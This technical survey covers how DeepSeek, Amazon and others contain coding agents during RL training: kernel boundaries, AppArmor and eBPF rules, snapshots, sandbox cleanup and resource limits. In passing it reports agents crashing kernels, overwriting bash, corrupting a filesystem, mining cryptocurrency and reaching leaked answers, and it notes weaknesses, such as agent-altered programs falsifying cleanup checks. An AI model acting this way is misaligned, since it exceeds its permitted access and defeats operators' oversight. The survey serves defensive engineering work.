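The experiment also provides little evidence about containment. Yuan and colleagues checked that agents' tools and tests behaved normally, but they do not report trying to crash the kernel or damage a neighbouring sandbox. Their sandbox looks suitable for short Python tasks on a machine where losing all the current rollouts is acceptable, but agents doing security exercises need a stronger boundary.

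### Can access rules prevent the damage?

An operator can also forbid particular actions inside a sandbox. DeepSeek does this with AppArmor, a security feature of the Linux kernel. An administrator writes a profile listing the files and sockets that a program may use, and the kernel checks this profile as well as the usual permissions. A program running as root normally passes the permission checks, but it still gets an error if the profile forbids the action.

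DeepSeek's profiles keep agents away from chronus's logs and communication sockets. They are mainly meant to protect the reward, but a similar rule could also protect a system program or block access to the file that crashed the kernel.

Rules about which files an agent may read or change are hard to write in advance. Blocking all changes to system programs would also block many package installations, so the operator has to decide which changes a task needs. A rule against reading /proc/kpagecgroup is easy to add after that file has caused a crash, but the next kernel bug may be somewhere else. The kernel also enforces these rules, so a kernel bug can defeat them.

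Agents can also respond to the rules by trying something more dangerous, as in the XFS case. Huang and colleagues state that their access controls "do not provide a general defense against destructive behavior", citing kernel bugs as an example. This seems right, since access rules can stop known routes to a file or service, and a separate kernel limits the harm from routes nobody predicted.

### Rules for the network

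A kernel boundary doesn't control which network addresses a sandbox can contact, so DeepSeek filters traffic with eBPF. This Linux feature runs small programs in the kernel when certain events occur, such as the arrival of a network packet. The trainer lists the domains or package mirrors a task may use, and DSec applies this list before the sandbox starts. A separate eBPF program for each sandbox then checks the address, port and protocol of its traffic and rejects anything not on the list.

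The trainer can change the rules while a sandbox is running. For example, it could allow package downloads during setup and block them before the agent starts work. This may prevent some of the wrong verdicts that occur when tests need a blocked connection.

An allowed service can still give an agent more than it should have, as DeepSeek found with the Go package proxy. A filter that checks only the destination can't distinguish a package the task needs from one that contains the answer. Network rules are better at blocking traffic that no task needs, such as the cryptomining at Alibaba, provided the operator applies them to every machine where the agent can run code.

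DeepSeek also separates the sandboxes from its GPU servers. They can communicate only through the platform's API server, which forwards commands, their output and requests for new sandboxes. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox therefore does not automatically gain a network path to the training program.

Sandman's network rules form two guards. The outbound guard blocks all outgoing traffic except replies and connections within the sandbox. It also blocks the cloud's metadata service. If the guard can't apply its rules, traffic stays blocked. The inbound guard lets only the trainer's containers and the host connect to execd. Both guards need the privilege to change network settings, and the agent's own container lacks that privilege.

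An unrelated container could once run commands in other sandboxes by reaching execd over the network. The inbound guard and execd's access tokens now prevent this. A microVM alone would not have prevented it, because the container didn't have to attack a kernel. gVisor's documentation warns more generally that an attacker may not need to escape from a container if a vulnerable service is reachable over the network.

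The guards make sandboxes slower to start. When Yan and colleagues created sandboxes one at a time, the median creation time rose from 2.2 seconds without guards to 3.7 seconds with both. The difference was less clear in bursts of 10,000 requests: delivering every sandbox took 315 seconds in one run with both guards, and between 237 and 282 seconds in three runs without them. An extra second or two matters little in a rollout that lasts many minutes, but it matters more for grading sandboxes because the trainer is waiting for the reward.

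## How is a damaged sandbox restored or replaced?

An operator rarely needs to repair an overwritten system program, because the agent's changes are stored in a separate layer. The operator can delete that layer and start another sandbox from the same image. However, this also deletes the agent's useful work, and starting from an image takes time. Operators therefore also save copies of running sandboxes, and some operators clean used sandboxes instead of replacing them.

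### What happens when an agent overwrites bash

DSec stacks a container's layers with overlayfs, a Linux filesystem that presents several directories as one. When a program opens a file, overlayfs searches from the writable layer down to the base system and uses the first copy it finds.

At first, /bin/bash exists only in the shared, read-only image. When an agent writes to it, overlayfs copies the file into the writable layer and changes the copy, a technique known as copy-on-write. Any program in that sandbox that starts bash now gets the agent's version, because overlayfs checks the writable layer first. The original in the shared image stays intact. When an agent deletes a file that is in the shared image, overlayfs can't remove it, so it places a marker in the writable layer that hides the file.

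The operator removes the false bash by discarding the writable layer. The next sandbox starts with an empty writable layer, so it uses the original bash. DSec's microVMs work the same way, except that the guest kernel manages the layers and the writable layer is on a virtual disk.

Some damage lies outside the layers. A process started from the agent's bash keeps running after that file is gone, so the platform also has to stop the processes. After a kernel crash, the operator has to restart the machine or virtual machine, and every program that was running on it is lost.

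A container's writable layer is a directory on an ordinary filesystem. A DeepSeek agent corrupted an XFS filesystem that probably held such directories, and deleting them would not have repaired the filesystem's damaged records. Someone would have had to repair or reformat the filesystem, but Huang and colleagues don't describe how DeepSeek recovered. The container images were probably safe, because DeepSeek keeps their contents on 3FS, a separate storage system that serves the whole cluster. Deleting a layer also can't reverse anything the agent has done over the network.

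### Saving a sandbox partway through

A disk snapshot saves a sandbox's files but not its running programs. DSec's disk snapshots store only what has changed since the version they build on. DeepSeek uses them mainly to build new tasks. An agent sets up a project in a sandbox and saves the result with the `pack_diff` function, so that other sandboxes can start from it. In one week of early 2026, DSec's microVMs used 4,889 snapshots.

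Saving only a patch takes less space but can leave out something the task needs. *Returning to Development States* (2026) describes an experiment that stopped an agent partway through a task and gave its progress to new agents in different forms. The task's tests depended on a database that Git did not track. New agents that started from a full snapshot succeeded in four of five attempts. Those that started from a Git patch failed all five attempts, as did those that started from scratch. In another task, where all the progress was in ordinary files, agents that started from a patch succeeded in all four attempts. The samples are very small, but the patch clearly failed in the first task because it did not contain the database.

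A memory snapshot also saves the programs that are running. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how this works at E2B, a company that provides sandboxes for agents. E2B briefly pauses the sandbox, saves its files and memory, and lets it continue. The customer can later start several sandboxes from the same snapshot, each with the same programs already running. Restoring a snapshot does not undo changes outside the sandbox. If an agent added a record to a remote database after the snapshot, a restored agent might add it again.

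The restored files and memory have to come from the same moment. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that restoring only the files leaves a running program holding file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk, while restoring only the program leaves it working on files that have changed since its state was saved.

The same applies to the agent's conversation. If the trainer restores the sandbox but leaves commands run after the snapshot in the conversation, the model will rely on changes that no longer exist. Removing those commands fixes the mismatch, but if the agent caused the damage, it also removes the steps that training should discourage. A trainer could avoid this by scoring the abandoned attempt as a failure before starting another from the snapshot.

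### A snapshot can preserve the damage

If an operator takes a snapshot after an agent has replaced bash, every sandbox started from that snapshot will have the replacement. A memory snapshot will also bring back any harmful process that was running when it was taken. A snapshot from before the agent's first command avoids both problems, but it contains none of the agent's work.

Snapshots can also leak answers. Some of DeepSeek's agents build tasks on the platform where others later train, and a builder may leave the reference answer behind. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues report, builders and trained agents use separate accounts, and DeepSeek removes leftover data from the writable layer before saving it.

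Deleting a leftover file from a microVM may not keep its contents out of snapshots, because snapshots copy disk blocks and a deleted file's contents usually stay on the disk until something overwrites them. An agent with root access could search the raw disk for an answer that no longer appears in any directory. Huang and colleagues do not say whether DeepSeek erases these blocks.

### Pausing a rollout when its training job stops

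DeepSeek's scheduler routinely interrupts training jobs to use its GPUs more efficiently. To continue an interrupted rollout, the trainer needs both the sandbox and the state of the agent's control program, which includes the conversation and the current position in the task. The trainer can't determine the next command without the control program's state, and that command may rely on edits and installed packages that exist only in the sandbox.

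When the control program still ran on the GPU machines, an interruption stopped it but not the sandbox. DSec therefore logged the agent's commands and their results. After an interruption, the training framework replayed the rollout, using the recorded result for each command that had already finished instead of running it again. This mattered because many commands have a different effect when repeated. For instance, a command that adds a line to a file would add it twice.

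DSec no longer needs this replay because the control program now runs in the sandbox. The sandbox and a separate worker container, which manages the rollout, together hold the rollout's complete state, so the GPU job can reconnect to them and continue when it restarts. Huang and colleagues say this removed the recovery code from the training framework and made failures simpler to handle.

However, thousands of idle sandboxes may occupy memory while they wait for GPUs, so the training framework has DSec pause them. To pause a container, DSec freezes all its processes and has Linux reclaim their memory. Linux moves their working data to disk and drops cached file contents that it can read again later. To resume the container, DSec starts loading the memory back and then unfreezes the processes.

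For a microVM, DSec saves a memory snapshot and ends the Firecracker process, which frees the memory. It later starts a new Firecracker process from the snapshot. In both cases, the next request to the sandbox wakes it automatically.

A frozen container still depends on the running kernel, so it would not survive a kernel crash. A microVM snapshot could survive one if the disk holding it is undamaged. Huang and colleagues did not measure how long pausing and resuming take or how much memory pausing frees.

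### How quickly can a sandbox go back?

Dong and colleagues compared six ways to save and restore a sandbox's files and processes. One of them uses CRIU, a Linux tool that writes a running process to disk and later recreates it. The researchers replayed searches in which an agent explores several possible fixes for a SWE-bench task and often returns to an earlier state. On average, each search involved about 26 saves and 28 restores.

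| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files and repeat earlier commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| Firecracker with incremental memory and disk snapshots | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CRIU with file copies | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox, Tencent's microVM system | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox, the team's own system | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

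Repeating commands was slow because the agent had to restart and redo its work. Copying files took only 4 per cent of that method's restore time.

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. Between one step and the next, about 12 per cent of the process's memory changed on average, and about 0.005 per cent of the files. To save the files, DeltaBox makes the current writable layer read-only and puts an empty one above it. To restore them, it switches to the earlier set of layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process and starts new copies from it, which share its memory until they change something. DeltaBox saves while the model is producing the next command, so the agent doesn't have to wait.

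*Planarian* (2026) describes a similar combination for containers, using CRIU for processes and ZFS, a copy-on-write filesystem, for files.

The frozen processes take up memory, and when DeltaBox kept them all, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 saves. It stayed flat when DeltaBox deleted copies the search could no longer return to and skipped saves after commands that only read files. Ordinary overlayfs copies a whole file before its first edit, even if the agent changes only one line. XFS can share the unchanged blocks between the two versions. Dong and colleagues found that this reduced the data written per edit from 320.5 to 174 KiB for files of 128 to 256 KiB.

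DeltaBox would probably not repair an overwritten bash, because it restores only the files in the task's repository, and bash is outside it. DeltaBox also does not save the guest kernel, which attempts in the same virtual machine share. E2B and CubeSandbox save the whole virtual machine and can recover from more kinds of damage, so part of DeltaBox's speed advantage comes from restoring less.

If a trainer uses DeltaBox to start a group of GRPO attempts, one attempt that crashes the kernel stops the whole group. DeltaBox can start up to 64 copies from one prepared process, taking 0.55 to 5.1 ms each.

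Measured restore times also depend on the sandbox's size and on when timing stops. *Readie* (2026) includes measurements of 50 snapshots with different sets of software packages, and models restore time as a fixed delay plus an amount that grows with the snapshot's size. Yan and colleagues created small CubeSandbox sandboxes from a snapshot in 0.08 seconds, about an eighth of the restore time that Dong and colleagues report. But Yan and colleagues used a later version of CubeSandbox and stopped timing before the first command had run.

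These differences matter most when an agent saves and restores constantly. In the searches, saving and restoring took 41.5 per cent of the running time with E2B and 1 to 2 per cent with DeltaBox. A trainer that restores a sandbox only once, after an accident, could use any of the faster methods. DeepSeek's containers last a median of 17.4 minutes, so a half-second delay would hardly be noticeable.

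### Why Git can't clean a used sandbox

An operator can clean a sandbox and reuse it instead of discarding it. Amazon built this option for grading sandboxes because its trainer often needs the same image several times within seconds. The obvious way to clean a sandbox is to run `git reset`, which can return the project's tracked files to an earlier version, and `git clean`, which deletes files that Git doesn't track.

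Yan and colleagues found that these commands do not restore the whole environment. Tests can install packages, write to the home directory, change the time zone or leave processes running, and Git tracks none of this. Inside the repository, a reset can also erase the uncommitted edits that some task images contain. An early version of Amazon's own check relied on Git's list of modified files, so it missed new edits to files already on the list when the sandbox started.

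Sandman now records a baseline when it creates the sandbox. The baseline covers the kinds of state that the engineers had seen grading change:

- the repository, including its Git settings and hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically)
- records of installed packages
- selected files in system, home and temporary directories
- environment variables, the time zone and running processes

This takes 0.4 to 0.8 seconds and up to 64 MiB. After grading, Sandman compares the sandbox with the baseline and reverses any differences it finds. If it can't, it deletes the sandbox. It also deletes every sandbox after eight reuses, which limits how many scores an undetected fault can affect.

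To test the baseline check, the team graded real patches after planting harmful changes in some of the sandboxes. Over 787 gradings, a plain Git reset led to 64 wrong results, including all 60 gradings that followed a planted change, while the baseline check led to none. This is strong evidence against relying on Git alone, but weaker evidence that the check catches every harmful change, because the team could plant only changes it had thought of.

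By default, the check skips shared memory and installed files more than two levels deep, and it never examines directory permissions. Yan and colleagues don't list the system files it covers, so it isn't clear whether it would detect a replaced bash. Because execd runs on the sandbox's own bash and Python, code that altered either program might also be able to falsify the check's result.

A baseline is also useless if the sandbox was already faulty when Sandman recorded it. One sandbox had a fault in pytest, a program that runs Python tests, before the sandbox was first used. Sandman reused it three times, and the team found four wrong zeros. The engineers never found the cause because the platform had deleted the sandbox before they could inspect it. Sandman now also retires any sandbox that gives no verdict or contradicts an earlier verdict on the same patch and tests. When the team tested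 this rule on past records, it would have caught two of three faulty sandboxes early but also removed three healthy ones.

How often cleaning works depends on the tasks. Sandman needed a fresh sandbox after 8 of 64,199 checks on SWE-bench Verified, but after 593 of 2,505 checks (23.7 per cent) on SWE-Gym, where tests often rebuild parts of the project. Across three pairs of training runs, reuse reduced the number of new sandboxes per grading by 29 per cent. It made no measurable difference to training speed, though a small difference could easily go undetected with only three pairs. Amazon has left reuse off by default, which seems sensible because the saving is modest and a missed fault can corrupt several scores.

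### How long does a fresh start take?

Yan and colleagues recorded a median of 17.4 seconds to create a new sandbox when the machine had to download the image, and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. The compressed images were between 1.3 and 8.4 GB. The true gap is probably larger, because the figures leave out 359 sandboxes that had no grading record and had longer downloads.

DeepSeek can't store every image on every machine. In one week, its tasks used more than 130 TB of images and other files, and the median container image served only three sandboxes within a job. But sandboxes read little of an image's data, between 4.2 and 13.3 per cent in samples for five programming languages. DSec therefore starts a container without downloading the whole image. It stores the list of files and their locations locally, and fetches the contents from 3FS when a program first reads them.

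Huang and colleagues tested this by starting 8,192 containers across ten machines for an evaluation job. They compared loading images on demand with downloading complete images first and with having every image already on the machines.

| How the machines got the images | Time to finish all tasks | Data written to disk per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Already stored locally | About 35 minutes | About 600 GB |
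| Loaded on demand | About 35 minutes | About 700 GB |
| Downloaded in full first | Over 60 minutes | Over 1,600 GB |

The machines wrote about 600 GB even when they already had all the images, so that much came from running the tasks and starting the containers. Downloading the images in full added more than 1,000 GB per machine, while loading them on demand added about 100 GB.

A second experiment compared two ways to provide a task's code and tools. In one, each sandbox unpacked a compressed archive into its own writable layer. In the other, DSec added the same files as a read-only layer that many sandboxes could share. The sandboxes replayed a fixed sequence of recorded commands, so differences in the agents' behaviour could not affect the result. The job took 79 minutes with archives and 45 minutes with shared layers, and the archives caused about 5.5 times as much disk writing.

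Both experiments ran on a separate test cluster, and Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs. The differences are too large for chance to explain easily, but operators with slower central storage may not see them. Loading on demand also makes a running sandbox depend on central storage. If 3FS fails, a program may be unable to open a file it hasn't used before, even though the sandbox started normally.

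Amazon decided against loading images on demand because that would have needed extra software on every machine. It keeps recently used images on local disks and can also start fresh sandboxes in advance. In three pairs of training runs, starting sandboxes in advance reduced the typical delay before grading from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds, but each sandbox reserved its full share of processor time and memory while it waited.

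## How do resource limits protect neighbouring sandboxes?

A separate kernel keeps a crash in one sandbox from affecting the others, but sandboxes on the same machine still share its processors, memory and disk. Operators therefore limit how much each sandbox can use. Linux enforces most limits on containers through control groups, a kernel feature that measures and restricts the resources a set of processes uses. The host fixes a microVM's memory and number of virtual processors at startup.

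### What each limit prevents, and what the agent sees

A processor limit stops a busy loop or a large parallel build in one sandbox from slowing down its neighbours. The kernel allows the sandbox a fixed amount of processor time in each short period, typically 100 milliseconds. A sandbox limited to two processors gets 200 milliseconds of processor time per period, and once its processes use that up, they wait for the next period. The agent sees slower commands but no error. Some programs count the host's processors instead of the sandbox's share. On a 96-processor host, a test runner may then start 96 workers that share two processors and each take up memory.

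Without a memory limit, one sandbox can use up the host's memory, and the kernel may then kill a process in any sandbox. If a sandbox has a limit and reaches it, the kernel kills a process inside that sandbox. The agent usually sees "Killed" and exit status 137, with no mention of memory. The kernel may instead kill the platform's helper program, as it did when Amazon fed endless output to an old version of execd, and the agent can then lose its connection to the sandbox.

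A limit on the number of processes guards against fork bombs, programs that keep starting copies of themselves. Containers on the same kernel share one pool of process IDs, so a fork bomb in one can stop the others from starting new processes. An agent that reaches the limit sees "Resource temporarily unavailable", even when it only tries to list a directory, because the shell has to start a new process to do so. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues describe a process limit. A memory limit gives some protection against fork bombs, since every process uses memory.

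Neither team describes a disk quota for containers, although agents have filled disks. Once a sandbox reaches its quota, writes fail with an error such as "No space left on device" or "Disk quota exceeded". The agent can recover by deleting files if it interprets the message correctly. Kubernetes, which Amazon uses to manage its containers, can also limit storage, but it removes a sandbox that exceeds the limit, which ends the rollout.

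When many sandboxes install packages at once, they all unpack files onto the same local disk. *LEGO-RL* describes a framework that reduces competition for the disk by writing these temporary files to a directory held in memory. On Kubernetes, such a directory counts towards the sandbox's memory limit, so a very large package could get a process killed instead of just taking up disk space.

Limits on captured output prevent cases like that of the DeepSeek agent whose endless printing took up tens of gigabytes. Execd keeps reading a program's output past the limit and discards the excess, because the program would soon stall if nothing read its output. The agent sees the shortened output and may miss an error message in the discarded part.

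A time limit ends commands that would otherwise hang. One common cause of hanging is a shell command with an unfinished block of text, because bash waits indefinitely for the rest. An old version of execd waited 300 seconds and then returned 124, the usual exit status for a timeout. Execd now checks the syntax first and rejects these commands in about 4 milliseconds. The check adds about 2 milliseconds to each valid command.

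When a command times out, execd kills the command's whole process group. In Amazon's tests, this removed every leftover process in seven of eight scenarios. In the eighth, a process survived because it had moved to its own session. Execd doesn't retry a timed-out command automatically, because the first attempt may have done part of its work. The agent has to find out what changed before it tries again.

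A lifetime limit removes sandboxes that are no longer in use. DSec's sample code sets an idle limit of 300 seconds. The agent gets no warning, and its next command fails because the sandbox is gone. An idle limit therefore has to be longer than the slowest response from the model. A limit on total age is harder to choose. At least 1 per cent of DeepSeek's containers and microVMs live for more than three hours, so a three-hour maximum could end some long tasks that were going well.

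### Overcommit or reserve?

Operators must also decide whether the sandboxes' combined limits may exceed the capacity of the machine they share. DSec overcommits its machines in this way because its sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model. About 90 per cent of its containers and microVMs use, on average, no more than 5 per cent of the processor capacity they request.

Kubernetes lets an operator set both the amount of each resource reserved for a container and the maximum the container may use. Sandman makes the two equal, so each sandbox's full allowance is reserved. In a 14-day sample of 198 sandboxes, Yan and colleagues found that average use was 10.5 per cent of the reserved processor time and 1.9 per cent of the reserved memory. The rest stayed idle, but it was guaranteed to be available if a sandbox needed it.

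Overcommitting fails when many sandboxes become busy together. Suppose a machine has 192 processor threads and 800 sandboxes, each limited to four threads. If the sandboxes use 5 per cent of their limits on average, they need 160 threads and everything runs normally. If a quarter of them start tests at the same moment that can each use all four threads, those 200 sandboxes alone need 800. A test suite that normally takes one minute would then take at least four, and some would reach their time limits. This is likely to happen in training, because one DeepSeek job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes at once and their rollouts go through similar phases.

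Overcommitting memory is more dangerous than overcommitting processor time. Sandboxes can take turns on a processor, but the host can't reuse memory that holds data without moving the data to disk or killing a process. The host can run out of memory even when every sandbox is below its own limit, and the process it kills may belong to an agent that did nothing unusual. Huang and colleagues report that DSec has run stably at very high densities, but not how often sandboxes lost processes this way or how many tests timed out on busy machines.

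Reserving resources for each sandbox avoids this competition, but new sandboxes may have to wait while most of the hardware is idle. A sandbox also can't exceed its reservation, so a test that needs 9 GiB will fail in an 8 GiB sandbox even if neighbouring sandboxes have hundreds of gigabytes unused.

Reservations also protect only the resources that the operator counts. Amazon's machines had enough processors and memory for its sandboxes but sometimes ran short of network addresses. In one batch of 1,000 sandboxes, Kubernetes put as many as 65 on a single machine, and 254 failed to get an address at the first attempt. In another batch, the engineers had asked for an even spread, so no machine received more than three sandboxes, and every sandbox got an address at the first attempt. All the sandboxes started eventually, but the slowest 1 per cent took at least 57 seconds in the uneven batch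 and at least 8 seconds in the even one. This was a single pair of batches on a shared cluster, so other conditions may have contributed to the difference.

### Making overcommitment safer

On a ten-machine test cluster, Huang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the pressure, all using existing Linux features.

The first avoids storing duplicate copies of files in memory. Linux keeps recently read file contents in spare memory, called the page cache, to avoid reading them from disk again. Containers on one kernel share this cache, but each microVM has its own. When 500 microVMs read the same Python library, each may store a copy, and the host may store another. DSec can present the image to each microVM as if it were memory (using virtio-pmem with DAX), so that they all read the host's single copy.

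In a real training workload, this reduced peak memory use by 40.2 per cent. It also raised the brief peak in processor use from 26.5 to 41.4 per cent, perhaps because the first read of each part of a file is slower. To keep track of the shared area, every guest needs memory equal to one sixty-fourth of that area's size. A 128 GB disk would use 2 GB of each guest's memory, so DeepSeek uses this method only for the read-only base system and tools.

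For larger, writable disks, DSec returns idle memory to the host. A guest kernel normally keeps memory after its programs have finished with it, because the guest itself isn't short of memory. DSec has the guest find file contents that no program has used for a while, discard them from memory, and report the free memory to the host. If a program needs those contents again, the guest rereads them from disk.

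Used alone, the second method reduced memory use over the whole run by 21.2 per cent but hardly changed the peak, probably because the guest can't return memory until that memory has been idle. Peak use matters more for keeping a machine from running out of memory, so the first method probably adds more safety. The second makes room for other sandboxes after a burst. Using both reduced memory use the most, but Huang and colleagues don't give a combined percentage.

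The third method protects urgent work, such as a game-playing agent with a time limit for each move. DSec marks other sandboxes as background work, which Linux runs only when no urgent task needs that processor. But on modern chips, each physical core runs two threads that share its circuits, so a background task on one thread still slows an urgent task on the other. DSec therefore also uses core scheduling, a Linux feature that keeps unrelated tasks off the second thread while an urgent task is running.

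The team tested this with a chess program. When background work took up half the machine's capacity, each step took 45.2 per cent longer than with no background work. Giving the background tasks lower priority improved step time by at most 3.4 per cent. Adding core scheduling reduced the slowdown to 17.3 per cent. The remaining slowdown came mostly from lower clock speeds on a busy chip and from competition for memory and cache.

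The test measured only the effect on urgent tasks. Background tasks lose some processor time under this policy, and if they include ordinary coding rollouts, those rollouts' tests may time out more often. The test also used only one kind of workload, a chess program.

### Refusing a sandbox when the machine is full

All these methods work better if a machine can refuse new sandboxes when it is short of resources. In DSec, a central service called the placement engine picks a few suitable machines at random and chooses the least busy of them. If it always chose the least busy machine in the cluster, a burst of requests would all go to the same machine before its reported load rose.

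The placement engine's information is still slightly out of date, because it collects load reports only periodically and DSec can create more than 5,000 sandboxes a second. Each instance of the engine adds its own recent placements to the reported load but can't account for those made by other instances. So the management program on the chosen machine makes the final decision. It checks the machine's current state and refuses the sandbox if resources are critically short, in which case the placement engine tries another machine. Huang and colleagues don't say what counts as critically short.

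This check happens only when a sandbox starts. A machine may accept 500 quiet sandboxes and then run out of memory when they all begin to compile code, so it still needs limits on the sandboxes already running. DSec also sets project quotas, which stop one team from taking the whole cluster. An agent with permission can create a subproject and manage sandboxes there, but it can't give the subproject more resources than the parent project has.

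Creating sandboxes puts its own load on the cluster. At Amazon, one evaluation requested them so quickly that it overloaded the service that approves new containers and disrupted other jobs. Sandman now limits each of its managers to 20 new sandboxes a second by default. No limit covers all jobs together, so several large jobs starting at once could still cause the same problem.

### Sandboxes left behind

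A sandbox can keep using resources after the program that requested it has stopped waiting. If Kubernetes takes too long to create a sandbox, the trainer that requested it stops waiting, and in early versions of Sandman the trainer's cleanup code could stop too. The sandbox then became ready with nothing left to use or delete it, while the trainer tried again and created another. The extra sandboxes can slow creation further, so more requests time out.

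In one stress test, Amazon's trainer created 13,516 sandboxes for rollouts, and Sandman deleted 7,612 of them. The other 5,904 remained until the job shut down, when Kubernetes garbage collection deleted them because their owner no longer existed. Agents could still have been using up to 1,723 of these, so at least 4,181 were abandoned. If a sandbox reserves all the resources it may use, it takes the same capacity from other jobs whether it is busy or abandoned. At Sandman's usual size, the abandoned sandboxes would have reserved more than 8,300 virtual processors and 32 TiB of memory.

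Sandman now keeps managing a sandbox even if the trainer has stopped waiting for it. It lets the creation finish, then deletes the sandbox or keeps it as a spare. If the deletion fails or the reply gets lost, Sandman retries until Kubernetes confirms the deletion.

Cleanup is harder when Kubernetes creates a sandbox but returns an error. Sandman attaches a random identifier to every request, so it can look up the sandbox by name and delete it only if the identifier matches. It checks because another job may have used the same name. A simpler program that deleted the named sandbox after any error removed the other job's sandbox in all 40 trials.

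Yan and colleagues tested the final version in 1,000 trials with a simulated Kubernetes service, cancelling requests or causing errors at 25 different points. No sandbox was left without an owner in these trials or in another 25 on a real cluster. But Sandman doesn't regularly search for abandoned sandboxes, so it would miss any caused by a fault the engineers haven't thought of. It can also lose its list of pending deletions if the program holding the list stops. Sandman then relies on garbage collection, which took about ten minutes in one job.

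A lifetime limit like DSec's covers unknown faults because it removes unused sandboxes regardless of why they were left running, but it works more slowly. In Amazon's test of OpenSandbox, an open-source sandbox manager, 191 sandboxes kept running after 215 cancelled requests. The engineers had set a lifetime of four hours instead of the default ten minutes, so those sandboxes could have held their resources for hours. An operator could use both approaches.

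### When a limit kills sound work

Limits that are too tight cause false zeros. Amazon's engineers found several while grading patches they knew to be correct. In SWE-Gym, 22 tasks from modin, a data-processing library, ran out of memory at 8 GiB but passed at 16 GiB. In another case, the grading software didn't specify a time limit, so execd stopped the tests after its default of 300 seconds. The correct patches passed when given 1,800 seconds. A 120-second limit on starting a sandbox, which included downloading its image, left nine of 280 tasks without a verdict.

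The right time limit depends on the stage of the rollout, so *LEGO-RL* gives each stage its own limit. Figures from 3,699 training attempts with a control program called OpenHands SDK support this approach.

| Stage | Typical time (median) | Slowest 1 per cent took at least |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the sandbox | 7.7 s | 275 s |
| Preparing the agent | 4.0 s | 8.4 s |
| Agent at work | 708 s | 2,801 s |
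| Running the tests | 4.1 s | 929 s |

A single limit for the whole attempt would have to be about 53 minutes to let 99 per cent of these attempts finish, and a sandbox that got stuck at the start could then waste most of an hour. Separate limits for each part of the attempt stop a stuck sandbox much sooner. They still have to be set carefully, because tests usually take four seconds but occasionally take a quarter of an hour. A 60-second limit would cut off between 1 and 10 per cent of test runs.

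The agent's control program also affects how often attempts reach a limit. In the same study, the trainer excluded 2.4 per cent of attempts with OpenHands SDK, 6.4 per cent with OpenCode and 7.1 per cent with Claude Code because of timeouts or failed setup. All three used the same sandbox system, but the main cause was timeouts with Claude Code and failed setup with OpenCode. Attempts also grew longer during training. With OpenHands SDK, the average rose from 46.6 to 83.1 turns, so a time limit that suits the first week of training may be too short by the end.

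Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured how resource limits change agents' scores. ZenML's summary of that work, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), reports that Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource configurations, and that scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, a repost on another website, gives p < 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

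ZenML's summary reports that raising the resource allowance to as much as three times each task's specification mainly prevented spurious failures. Above that, agents solved problems they couldn't solve before, perhaps because they could do things like install a large library or try many solutions at once. A higher limit can therefore correct the score, but raising it further can effectively make the task easier.

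Smaller effects are hard to detect because agents' scores vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified with three models. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even when the models' sampling was set to be as predictable as possible. An operator who ran the benchmark once under each of two memory limits therefore couldn't reliably detect a difference of less than about 4 points.

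Anthropic's comparison concerns evaluation. The effect could be larger or smaller in training, because the model can adapt to the limits, for example by no longer running test suites that need a lot of memory. This adaptation may be useful if the model will later work on small machines.

Generous limits require much less reserved memory under overcommitment. If Sandman raised its memory limit from 8 to 24 GiB, it would have to reserve three times as much for every sandbox, including the great majority that use almost none. DSec could raise the limit without reserving more memory, but a few runaway programs could then exhaust the machine's memory sooner. Kubernetes operators can also compromise by reserving a modest amount for each sandbox and setting a higher maximum. Amazon's sandboxes used about 2 per cent of their reserved memory on average, so this compromise would probably save more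 sound rollouts than it put at risk, provided that each machine refused new sandboxes when its actual memory use became high.

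## What does containment cost?

To contain agents, operators buy or rent machines, reserve capacity for idle sandboxes, and spend engineers' time. They also accept differences between a sandbox and a real computer, and they sometimes stop training altogether. No operator has published a total cost, and some of these items have no monetary figures.

| Cost | What operators have published | What is missing |
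|---|---|---|
| Machines | Machines, memory and sandboxes; for Amazon, also a share of GPU spending | Total spending |
| Idle reservation | Time spent waiting and the share of the reservation used | Its cost in money |
| Engineering work | Numbers of tests, faults and fixes | Staff time |
| Lost fidelity | Tests whose result changes behind a barrier | The effect on the finished model |
| Halted training | Dates, and an estimate of what monitoring costs | The cost of the delay |

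### How many sandboxes fit on a machine?

One unit of DSec has nearly 160 machines, with about 30,000 processor cores and 250 TB of memory in total. At its busiest it runs about 380,000 sandboxes, or some 2,400 per machine. Dividing the memory by the number of sandboxes gives roughly 0.66 GB each. Sandman reserves 8 GiB for each sandbox, about 13 times as much. Yan and colleagues calculate that only 21 sandboxes of that size fit on an Amazon c5d machine with 96 virtual processors. The machine has enough processors for 46, so memory runs out while more than half of them are still free.

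The two memory figures differ by a factor of 13, but they measure different things and don't show how much memory each company's sandboxes need. DeepSeek's 0.66 GB is the physical memory available per sandbox when the unit is fullest. A single sandbox can have a higher limit, and DSec's sample code sets one of 4 GiB. Amazon's 8 GiB is a guarantee, and its sandboxes used only about 0.15 GiB on average. The two companies also count different things. DSec's total may include very small jobs, and some of its peak load may run on rented machines outside the 160. When Amazon reached its own peak of 11,858 simultaneous sandboxes, it had given each one just 128 MiB.

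DSec also uses tens of storage servers, each with 300 TB of solid-state disks, to supply image data to its sandboxes. DeepSeek already used this storage system for training, so it didn't have to build one for sandboxes, but another company might have to.

A stronger boundary can reduce the number of sandboxes per machine. Huang and colleagues report running at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs stably on one machine. At those densities, putting every sandbox in a microVM with its own kernel would take four times as many machines as using containers. But they call these demonstrated operating points "rather than hard limits", so the real ratio could be higher or lower. DeepSeek also uses microVMs for different work, such as security exercises, which may need more memory than an ordinary bug fix. Firecracker's overhead of less than 5 MB explains very little of the gap. Heavier tasks and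 duplicate copies of files in memory probably explain more.

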